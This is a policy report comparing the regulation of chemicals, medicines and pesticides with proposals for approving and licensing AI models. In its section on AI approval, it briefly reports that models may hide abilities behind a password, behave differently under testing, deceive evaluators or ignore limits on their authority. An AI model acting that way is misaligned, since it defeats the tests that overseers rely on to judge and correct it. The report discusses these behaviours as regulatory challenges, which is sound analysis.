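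The Commission estimated in 2003 that REACH would cost the chemical industry and its customers between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years. About €2.3 billion of this would be direct costs to the chemical industry, mostly for testing and registration. In its 2018 review, the Commission estimated that registration for the first two deadlines alone had cost about €2.5 billion, with the 2018 deadline still to come. The early estimate of direct costs was therefore somewhat too low.

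The benefits are much harder to estimate. In 2003, the Commission estimated health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years by assuming that REACH would reduce the total burden of disease by 0.1 percent. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, the benefits would be €5 billion and might not cover the costs. The estimate shows that a small improvement in health could justify the expense, but it is not evidence that REACH has achieved one.

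In 2020 the Commission announced a revision to fix some of these problems, but it has now given up on a new law. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said the Commission would not issue the proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Industry feared uncertainty, and some supporters of stricter rules feared that a more right-wing Parliament would weaken the existing ones. Julian Schenten of the environmental law group ClientEarth warned that a full revision might end with REACH being dismantled, according to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*, citing Politico.

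REACH therefore remains in force, and the Commission plans to amend only its technical annexes, with the agreement of national governments but without a full vote in Parliament. This limits what it can change. The annexes contain the data requirements, so the Commission could still ask for more tests at low tonnages. The exemption for polymers is in the main text, and the National Law Review reports that ending it appears to be off the table. Another possible change concerns people's exposure to many chemicals at once, which REACH largely ignores because it assesses substances one at a time. As of September 2026 it was unclear whether the Commission would require companies to allow for such mixtures, according to the National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*

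### The American approach

In the United States, by contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring new tests. A company that wanted to sell a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead.

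The EPA could order tests, but it generally had to show first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people might be exposed. Evidence of risk is hard to find without tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had banned or limited only five existing chemicals under the act.

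More data would not always have been enough for the EPA to restrict a chemical. Asbestos was among the most thoroughly studied hazards when the EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out nearly all products that contained it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately, and the court found that the agency had not properly considered any option between a ban and no action.

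The court also faulted the EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes made without asbestos, which might not work as well. It thought some of the ban's benefits were far too small for their cost. The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives and cost between $128 million and $227 million. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the act for the next 25 years.

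The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act amended TSCA in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The agency must now evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines and reach a finding on each new chemical before a company can sell it. It can also order tests more easily. In March 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, the EPA issued a ban on chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported.

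The reformed act still requires no minimum set of data for existing chemicals, so the EPA does much of the work that REACH assigns to companies. The EU adopted its asbestos ban in 1999, before REACH existed, through a restriction for which the authorities had to make the case. The ban is therefore weaker evidence for registration than the difference in data. European companies had to submit files on more than 20,000 substances, while the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 existing ones.

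### Tonnage, training compute and documentation

*AI Model Registries*, a 2024 paper on official registers of AI models, includes REACH among its precedents and describes it as broader than the US Food and Drug Administration's registries, with more extensive requirements for safety data and for risk management along the whole supply chain. That description is fair, but the quality of the files companies submit under REACH suggests that an AI register would also need staff to check what developers submit.

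*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues more generally for using something easy to measure as an initial filter. One of its examples is the EPA's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration and go further only if they do. The paper is more cautious about using compute to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. REACH uses tonnage in much the same way. A company that makes 10 tonnes of a solvent must investigate the solvent's dangers, but the results of that investigation determine whether a workshop needs an extraction fan.

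Tonnage, however, approximates exposure to a chemical, while training compute approximates a model's capabilities, which are more like a chemical's toxicity. The nearest equivalent of tonnage would be the number of people who use a model. That number might be a sensible trigger for rules on harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but it would be a poor one for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed, because a single user might be able to cause one.

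Exposure scenarios could be a template for the documents that developers give deployers. A developer might state that it had tested a model for summarising patients' records, provided that a doctor checks each summary. A hospital that wanted to drop the doctor's check could ask the developer to assess the new use, assess it itself and notify a regulator, or keep the check. This would partly answer Wang and colleagues' objection that developers cannot foresee how people will use their models, because developers would have to assess only the uses they knew about.

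Under REACH, a customer who only dilutes a solvent remains a downstream user, but one who turns it into a new substance becomes a manufacturer and must register that substance if they make a tonne or more of it a year. SB 1047 similarly defined anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale as a developer.

The comparison is weakest on testing. Chemists have standard methods for measuring toxicity and can often estimate a level of exposure below which a substance does no harm. Tests of AI models are much less settled, and nobody has defined the equivalent of a safe dose for a model's advice. A hospital could follow every condition in the developer's document and still not know how often the model's summaries would be wrong for its own patients.

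## How medicines are approved for stated uses

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug for at least one stated use, known as an indication. Examples include lowering blood pressure in adults and treating a particular type of leukaemia. This is stricter than REACH, which lets a company start selling a chemical before anyone has checked the quality of its data. The drug's maker must supply the proof, but what it must prove depends on what it says the drug is for.

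### From the first trial to the approved label

A developer first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, the developer must send the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details, trial plans and any data from earlier human research, according to the FDA's patient guide *Step 3*. Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process* explains that the developer must then wait 30 days, or until it has met the FDA's requests, before recruiting anyone.

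Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and show how much of the drug people can tolerate. In phase 2, developers give the drug to up to a few hundred patients with the condition to see whether it seems to work and to find a suitable dose. In phase 3, they test it in hundreds or thousands of more varied patients and compare it with a placebo, an existing treatment or both, according to the Merck Manual. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

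The developer then submits its results and a proposed label, and a team of FDA experts has 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. The drug must be safe under the conditions on the label, and there must be "substantial evidence" that it does what the label claims. The FDA weighs safety against effectiveness. It may accept a drug that damages the heart if the drug cures a deadly cancer, but it would reject the same drug as a treatment for headaches. If it approves the drug, it also approves the exact text of the label, including the indication, dose and warnings.

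Trials often miss rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no case. Makers must therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval and add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard. The FDA can order further studies or withdraw approval.

### The disasters behind the law

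Before 1938, federal law prohibited adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require safety tests. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments nationwide. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

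Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required makers to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court called this premarket approval the act's most substantial innovation. But the FDA had the burden of proof, and a maker could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days.

This deadline nearly let thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, onto the American market. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, delayed it by repeatedly asking the company for more information. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. There were 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for what it called research.

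The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 gave the FDA more time and control over human trials, and moved the burden of proof to the maker. They also required makers to prove that a drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier investigation of drug companies, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass it.

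### Who decides what a drug is for

The FDA approved minoxidil tablets in 1979 for severe high blood pressure. Some patients taking them grew unwanted hair. The maker had to run new trials before it could sell a minoxidil lotion for baldness, which the FDA approved in 1988. Dermatologists have long prescribed low doses of the tablets for hair loss, though the FDA has not approved them for that use.

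Doctors may legally prescribe a medicine for uses the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label prescribing, but companies may not directly promote such uses, as Dartmouth (2006) explained in a press release. The states license doctors, and patients can sue them for malpractice. A doctor need not notify the FDA or write an assessment, whereas REACH imposes such duties on a business that departs from a supplier's conditions. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a case that included off-label promotion of the antidepressant Paxil for children. The promotion rule has since become harder to enforce because a federal appeals court later that year overturned a sales representative's off-label promotion conviction on free-speech grounds.

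Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, measured how common the practice was, using a nationally representative 2001 survey of the drugs that doctors prescribed for each diagnosis. For 160 common drugs, they classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 21 percent of use was off-label, and 73 percent of that had little or no scientific support. So about 15 percent of all use of these drugs was neither approved by the FDA nor backed by good evidence. The share of off-label use that lacked strong support was highest in psychiatry, at 96 percent.

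Those data are now 25 years old. Eguale and colleagues (2016) studied about 46,000 primary-care patients in Quebec and found a lower off-label share, about 12 percent of prescriptions. About four-fifths of those off-label prescriptions lacked strong evidence. Patients on well-supported off-label prescriptions had side effects about as often as patients on approved ones, but the rate was roughly 50 percent higher when the evidence was weak. Doctors may not always know which kind of prescription they are writing. When Chen and colleagues (2009) asked American physicians whether the FDA had approved particular drugs for particular uses, the physicians were right only about half the time.

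Drug approval is therefore a weaker control on use than it looks. It mainly makes companies pay for trials of the uses they want to advertise. For all other uses, the law relies heavily on the judgement of the licensed doctor who prescribes the drug.

### Stricter controls for riskier drugs

In 2007 Congress allowed the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits would outweigh its risks only with precautions beyond a label and a doctor's prescription. A REMS may require little more than a leaflet for patients, but the strictest ones control who can prescribe, dispense and take the drug.

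Thalidomide is now under one of the strict programmes. The FDA eventually approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and it was later found to treat a blood cancer. Doctors and pharmacies must be certified before they prescribe or dispense it, patients must enrol, and those who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. These conditions apply even to off-label prescriptions. The maker has to run the programme, so this upstream rule also affects patients. The FDA can also end a programme, as it did in 2025 for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that had required regular blood tests.

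The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their potential for abuse, their accepted medical uses and how dependent people become on them. Doctors cannot prescribe Schedule I drugs, such as heroin. Prescriptions for Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone and fentanyl, cannot be refilled. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and keep records, and the agency limits how much companies may make of each Schedule II drug.

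The approval process did not prevent the opioid epidemic. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, with a label saying that slow absorption was believed to reduce abuse. Users soon learned to crush the tablets to defeat the slow release. In 2007 an affiliate of the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risks. The FDA had judged the drug by its effects on patients who took it as directed, which were a poor guide to its effects when many people did not.

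### Cost and delay

Developing a drug can take up to ten years, and the FDA's review is a small part of that. The median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, partly because companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund more reviewers. Most of the time and money goes on trials. Wouters and colleagues (2020) estimated a median cost of roughly $1 billion per new drug, including failed trials and the cost of capital, and other estimates are more than twice as high. These figures overstate the cost of regulation, since companies would run some trials anyway.

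The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the cost of regulation. In a 1973 paper on the 1962 amendments, he noted that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier growth of the drug market to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all the shortfall to the law. He also thought few drugs before 1962 had been ineffective, because doctors soon stopped prescribing those that did not work. He estimated that the law's net cost to consumers was equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

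Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that something other than the American rules, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused much of the decline, although the rules may still have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

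Peltzman's view of ineffective drugs also looks too generous. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review about 3,400 products that it had approved on safety alone, and it eventually found that over 1,000 were ineffective. Some of these sold poorly, so the count overstates how much money patients wasted. Peltzman was still probably right that the law delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but probably wrong about how many. His work also illustrates why any approval agency faces a bias toward caution, since the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to see than the people who die waiting for a good one.

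### Approval and lawsuits

In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court rejected a brand-name drug maker's defence that FDA approval protected it from claims that its label was inadequate. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic in 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, by IV push, a method meant to inject the drug directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm.

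The label warned about gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but did not specifically warn about IV push. An IV drip would have almost eliminated the risk. There was evidence that the assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of pain. The jury nevertheless decided that these mistakes did not excuse Wyeth, and set damages at $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic.

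Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both the jury and the FDA, which had approved the label's wording. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because an FDA regulation allowed makers to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth had reason to do so, since at least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to amputations, and it had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. The majority held that the maker is responsible for its label at all times. It added that makers know more about their drugs than the FDA, which has limited resources and 11,000 drugs to monitor, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers the agency has missed. Justice Breyer agreed with the result but cautioned that lawsuits might sometimes interfere with the FDA's work or raise prices so much that sick people cannot get their drugs.

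Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it on their own. A drug maker's liability therefore depends on whether it can change the label. The Court has since considered a related question about pesticide labels in *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

### Proposals to approve AI models

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a drug company has to spend about a billion dollars convincing the FDA before it can sell a drug, and that AI companies should face at least as much.

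The most detailed plan, *Certified Safe*, draws mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would first need permission, which would depend partly on its security against theft. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would propose a test for each. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy the model and with what safeguards.

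The plan's main evidence for this approach is that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That impressive record excludes the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved. Boeing later paid over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the agency, whose approval process depends on honest data from the companies seeking approval.

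The FDA's approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the model has no indication, or stated use. A phase 3 trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure because the developer has said what the drug is for, which patients should take it and at what dose. No trial could cover all the uses of a language model, and a regulator could not weigh risks against benefits as the FDA does, because the benefits differ with each use. When a company does state a purpose, the FDA's approach works for AI too. By May 2024 the agency had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans.

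A regulator could instead test a model for a few dangers that do not depend on its purpose. This would resemble the 1938 act more than the 1962 amendments, since the regulator would check whether the product was safe, not whether it worked. Massengill's elixir was poisonous whatever people took it for. Similarly, a model that ignores limits on its authority is a problem whether it is used in a bank or a hospital. OpenAI shelved its newest model in September 2026 after its own tests raised this concern, so testing can sometimes find such faults before release.

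*Certified Safe* also proposes separate requirements for different forms of deployment, such as publishing a model's weights, giving customers access through the developer's servers, or using the model only inside the company. This is closer to a REMS than to an indication, because it restricts access to the product rather than the purpose it is used for. Such restrictions would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer has no equivalent of a certified pharmacy once anyone can download the model. Most AI users also have no equivalent of a doctor. If the regulator approved a model for drafting letters and someone used it to plan chemotherapy, a licensed professional might not review the decision.

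Testing an AI model for even a short list of dangers is hard. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that approval works where there are "large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI does not fit this description (quoted in *Certified Safe*). The FDA has decades of data on how drugs cause heart problems, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers have shown that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password, and in some experiments chatbots have deceived their evaluators without such training.

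The computing threshold raises the same problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as capable as those at its threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028. If the threshold did not change, the regulator would either face far more applications or miss dangerous models that needed less computing power.

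Despite these problems, *Certified Safe* rejects regulating only applications. A thief could steal a model before anyone had built an application with it, and a company could use a dangerous model internally without selling it. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that one feature of drug approval might carry over to AI. Drug companies depend on a steady supply of new products, so they have good reason not to anger the agency that approves them, and AI developers replace their models even faster.

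Proposals in 2026 mostly kept the idea of approval but disagreed about who should have the power to refuse it. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted a federal agency patterned on the FAA that could block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, this body would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market.

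A voluntary stage would give testers time to improve their methods, but a company could still release a model that failed. Hatheway (2026) raised this objection to an earlier White House idea in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She contrasted AI with the drug industry, where independent verification is normal. Drug companies run or pay for most of their own trials, but the FDA sets the rules, examines the data and can refuse approval.

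*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Models would not need an indication, but someone would still have to assign each one to a level. Lorica (2026), who generally prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, raises the same difficulty in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* about a proposal to make companies evaluate their internal models before using them to build new ones. He finds the proposal more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would judge whether a model was safe enough.

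Any approval law for AI would also have to settle how approval affects a developer's liability. If developers could add safeguards without waiting for permission, the reasoning in *Wyeth* would leave them liable for dangers they discovered after release. But if every change to an approved model needed the regulator's prior consent, a developer could argue, as generic drug makers have, that the law had prevented it from fixing the problem.

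## How pesticide registration and labels bind users

In the United States, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) regulates both the makers and the users of pesticides through the product's label. It covers weedkillers, insecticides, rat poisons and many disinfectants. The maker must sell the product with a label that the EPA has approved, and the user must follow that label. Unlike a doctor, who may prescribe a medicine for a use its label does not mention, a farmer who sprays a pesticide on an unlisted crop usually breaks federal law.

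### Registration and the approved label

A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. The company submits the formula, its test results, evidence of possible harm and a proposed label, according to Justice Brett Kavanaugh in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the weedkiller Roundup. Under the original 1947 act, the Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a pesticide. Congress rewrote the act in 1972 and put the newly created EPA in charge. The agency may now register a product only if it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects" on health or the environment.

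The EPA decides whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. A weedkiller that sometimes damages nearby trees might pass this test if farmers would otherwise lose much of their harvest, but might fail if it were only used to tidy garden paths. In 1996, Congress made an exception for residues on food. The EPA must find "a reasonable certainty of no harm" from them, and benefits to farmers generally cannot justify residues that fail that standard.

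The act requires the EPA to consider what happens when people use a pesticide "in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice", so the agency has to predict how users will behave and cannot assume that everyone follows instructions.

The same weighing of costs and benefits determines which warnings a label needs. A pesticide is "misbranded", and illegal to sell, if its label is false or misleading or omits a necessary warning. After approval, the maker must use the approved label, get the EPA's permission for most changes, and report new evidence of harm. The agency reviews each registration every 15 years, but it can at any time demand more data, require new warnings or cancel the registration.

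FIFRA prohibits using a pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". Under the statute's definition of that phrase, a grower may apply less than the stated dose, or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop, unless the label says otherwise. A grower whose insecticide is labelled for aphids on tomatoes can therefore usually spray it at whiteflies on tomatoes, but not at aphids on lettuce.

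REACH lets a business depart from a supplier's conditions if it assesses the new use itself, but the lettuce grower has no such option under FIFRA. Instead, the pesticide's maker can apply to add lettuce to the label, a state can register the extra use to meet a special local need, or the EPA can grant an emergency exemption.

The prohibition applies even to people who have never dealt with the maker. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in *Durnell* that it covers someone who buys Roundup at a local shop and sprays it in his backyard. Thomas doubts that Congress has the power to regulate that person, but no other justice joined his opinion.

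Federal penalties for farmers are small, and lower than those for manufacturers and commercial sprayers. The statute sets a maximum civil fine of $1,000 per offence for a farmer treating his own land, before adjustment for inflation, and the EPA can impose it only after an earlier warning or citation. A knowing violation can also bring up to 30 days in jail.

### Who may buy and spray restricted pesticides

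The EPA classifies pesticides for general use, restricted use or both. Anyone can buy a general-use product. The agency restricts a product if an ordinary label would not be enough to prevent unreasonable harm, including harm to the person applying the pesticide. Paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill someone who swallows a mouthful, is a restricted-use pesticide.

Only certified applicators, or people they directly supervise, may apply restricted pesticides. States run the certification programmes under EPA-approved plans. Commercial applicators must pass written exams, while farmers who treat their own land can qualify through an exam or a training course. Both must renew their certification at least every five years. Supervised workers also need training. Their supervisor must be immediately reachable but need not be present unless the label requires it. Some products, including the weedkillers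 paraquat and dicamba, have labels that allow only certified applicators to use them.

Dealers may sell restricted products only to certified applicators or to people buying on their behalf. They must record the buyer, the applicator's certification, the product, the quantity and the date, and keep these records for at least two years. An inspector investigating a damaged orchard can therefore use them to identify nearby buyers of the chemical.

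That inspector usually works for the state. FIFRA gives states with adequate laws the primary responsibility for enforcing the rules on use, though the EPA can take over if a state fails to act. States can also set stricter rules on sale and use, or ban a pesticide altogether, but they cannot require a different label.

### Dicamba

Dicamba has been the hardest recent test of this system. Farmers have used it against broadleaf weeds since the 1960s, mostly before planting, because it can evaporate after spraying and drift onto other people's crops. Ordinary soybeans are extremely sensitive to it. In 2016 the EPA approved spraying a less volatile version "over the top" of growing soybeans and cotton that Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate dicamba.

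Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, counted 2,708 official investigations of dicamba damage in the 2017 season and estimated that the chemical had injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4 percent of the national crop. The EPA responded that autumn with stricter labels, which limited use of the products to certified applicators and people under their supervision and lowered the maximum wind speed for spraying. In 2018 it ended supervised use and shortened the hours for spraying, and in 2020 it added larger buffers and cut-off dates. In 2021 the agency still received about 3,500 reports of damage, covering more than a million acres of soybeans. Several rounds of stricter labels had not solved the problem, although these figures can't be used to tell whether drift became more or less common, because investigations and reports are different measures and many of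 the reports were unverified.

Courts have twice overturned the dicamba registrations. In June 2020, a federal appeals panel vacated the EPA's 2018 approval (Fletcher, 2020, *Nat'l Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA*). According to a later ruling, *CBD v. EPA* (2024), the panel found that the agency had assumed users would follow the label, despite evidence that its instructions were "difficult if not impossible" to follow. The panel also found that the agency had ignored the cost to farmers who bought dicamba-tolerant seed only to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray, and the social harm of setting neighbours against each other.

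In Capital Press' *Broader pesticide implications expected from dicamba ruling*, Chris Novak of the industry group CropLife America objected that the court had set an "impossible standard" by requiring the EPA to "anticipate all illegal uses". This overstates what the court required. The statute requires the EPA to consider common practice, and breaking an instruction is likely to become common practice if farmers can hardly ever comply with it. Rare misuse, such as a farmer pouring dicamba into a neighbour's irrigation pond, would not fall under that requirement.

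The EPA approved the products again later in 2020. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona overturned that approval too, this time because the agency had not followed the required procedures for public input. The EPA let farmers use existing stocks that summer, so over-the-top spraying stopped only in 2025.

On 6 February 2026 the agency approved three dicamba products for two more growing seasons. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* sets out the conditions. Farmers may apply at most one pound per acre a year, half the old limit, and must add twice as much of an agent that reduces evaporation. They may not spray:

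- in winds below 3 or above 10 miles per hour
- in the first hour after sunrise, or from two hours before sunset
- within 48 hours before expected rain, or on saturated soil
- when the temperature will reach 95°F
- within 240 feet of the field's downwind edge, unless they take extra precautions
- when sensitive crops are downwind.

On a June day with 15 hours of daylight, the timing rule leaves 12 hours for spraying, and the wind, rain and temperature rules can rule out most or all of those hours. A farmer with several hundred acres and one sprayer may have to choose between breaking the rules and losing the crop to weeds. The EPA found no unreasonable risk when farmers apply dicamba "according to label directions", but this doesn't settle whether farmers can follow those directions, the question that decided the 2020 case. However, the EPA made the approval temporary so that it can review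 damage reports and compliance before deciding whether to renew it.

Both sides have gone to court. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the environmental groups that won in 2020 and 2024 have challenged the new approval, which expires on 6 February 2028. The American Soybean Association (2026) has challenged some of its conditions. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026) alleges that the EPA offered Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, a choice of restrictions, and that the final label closely resembles the ones Bayer picked. The group is suing the agency over related records, so it is not a neutral source. Some negotiation is to be expected anyway, because makers propose their own labels under FIFRA.

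Violations are also hard to detect, because dicamba vapour can leave a field days after an application, whether or not the application was lawful, and several neighbours may have sprayed the same week. Applicators must keep detailed records, but they write these themselves.

### When a label blocks a lawsuit

FIFRA also affects what injured people can claim from manufacturers. States may not impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has twice decided how far this provision displaces, or preempts, state tort law.

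In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller Strongarm had stunted their crops in alkaline soil, although its label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. The Supreme Court held that claims about defective design, inadequate testing or broken warranties could go ahead because they did not concern what the label must contain. Claims for fraud and failure to warn did, but they could survive if the state duty was equivalent, or "parallel", to FIFRA's ban on misbranding. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the Texas duties met that test.

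John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. According to the National Law Review, the jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence but agreed that the label should have warned of cancer, and awarded him $1.25 million. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had never required such a warning. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer, however, classifies glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

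On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Durnell by seven votes to two. Both parties accepted that a state tort duty to warn is a labelling requirement. Before registering Roundup, the EPA had to decide that its label contained every necessary warning, and Monsanto then had to use that label until the agency approved or required another. Writing for the majority, Kavanaugh concluded that the approved label was itself a federal requirement and that a Missouri duty to add a cancer warning was "in addition to" it.

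Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* because the peanut farmers had complained that Strongarm did not work properly on their land. The EPA examines whether farm pesticides are safe but generally does not check whether they work, so it had not judged Strongarm's effectiveness when it approved the label. He relied more heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court held that federal approval of a medical device preempted state safety claims under a nearly identical provision.

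Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. In her view, the requirement is FIFRA's general rule against misbranding, which, like Missouri law, requires adequate warnings. She considered the EPA's approval only rebuttable evidence that a label complies, citing a provision that makes registration "prima facie evidence" of compliance and never a defence to an offence under the act. She added that if label approval blocked every additional warning, the Court in *Bates* would have had no reason to send the farmers' failure-to-warn claim back to the lower courts.

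Her best example also involved Roundup. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn users the product could leak. The agency soon decided that the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. The fine is hard to reconcile with the government's assurance at oral argument, which Kavanaugh cited, that the EPA does not bring such cases against companies using approved labels.

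Kavanaugh replied that the provision about registration covers only federal enforcement, and that it would be odd to punish a company retroactively for using the label it had to use. Jackson answered that Monsanto could have applied to change the label, and that the EPA had at least six times allowed companies to add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. The majority thought a cancer warning needed the EPA's permission. But even if it did not, Kavanaugh wrote, the EPA had not required one, so a state that required one would be adding to federal law.

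The majority deals better with the unfairness of punishing Monsanto, but Jackson explains the registration provision and *Bates* more convincingly. Jackson and Kavanaugh also disagree about how regulators learn of danger. Jackson thinks lawsuits encourage makers to look for harms and report them, while Kavanaugh thinks the reporting duties, the EPA's reviews and the public's right to petition the agency are enough. The history of glyphosate gives some reason to doubt Kavanaugh's view. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned part of the EPA's 2020 review, including its conclusion about cancer, but the label stayed the same.

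The decision could end or narrow tens of thousands of claims, according to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). Congress could reverse it. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the House had already removed language on uniform pesticide labels from a farm bill, and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna promised a bill to end pesticide companies' liability protections.

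### Pesticide labels and AI usage policies

AI developers also restrict what customers may do with a model, but their usage policies are contract terms. Breaking a policy is not in itself an offence, although what the person does with the model may be one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of a customer who breaks the policy, and one that publishes the weights can sue for breach of the licence. Someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the licence.

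A law modelled on FIFRA would make the developer's conditions binding on anyone who uses the model. If companies could write conditions with the force of law, some would probably forbid things that merely annoyed them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read a federal hacking law narrowly, partly because the broader reading would have made criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies. FIFRA limits what companies can impose on users by having a public agency review the label first.

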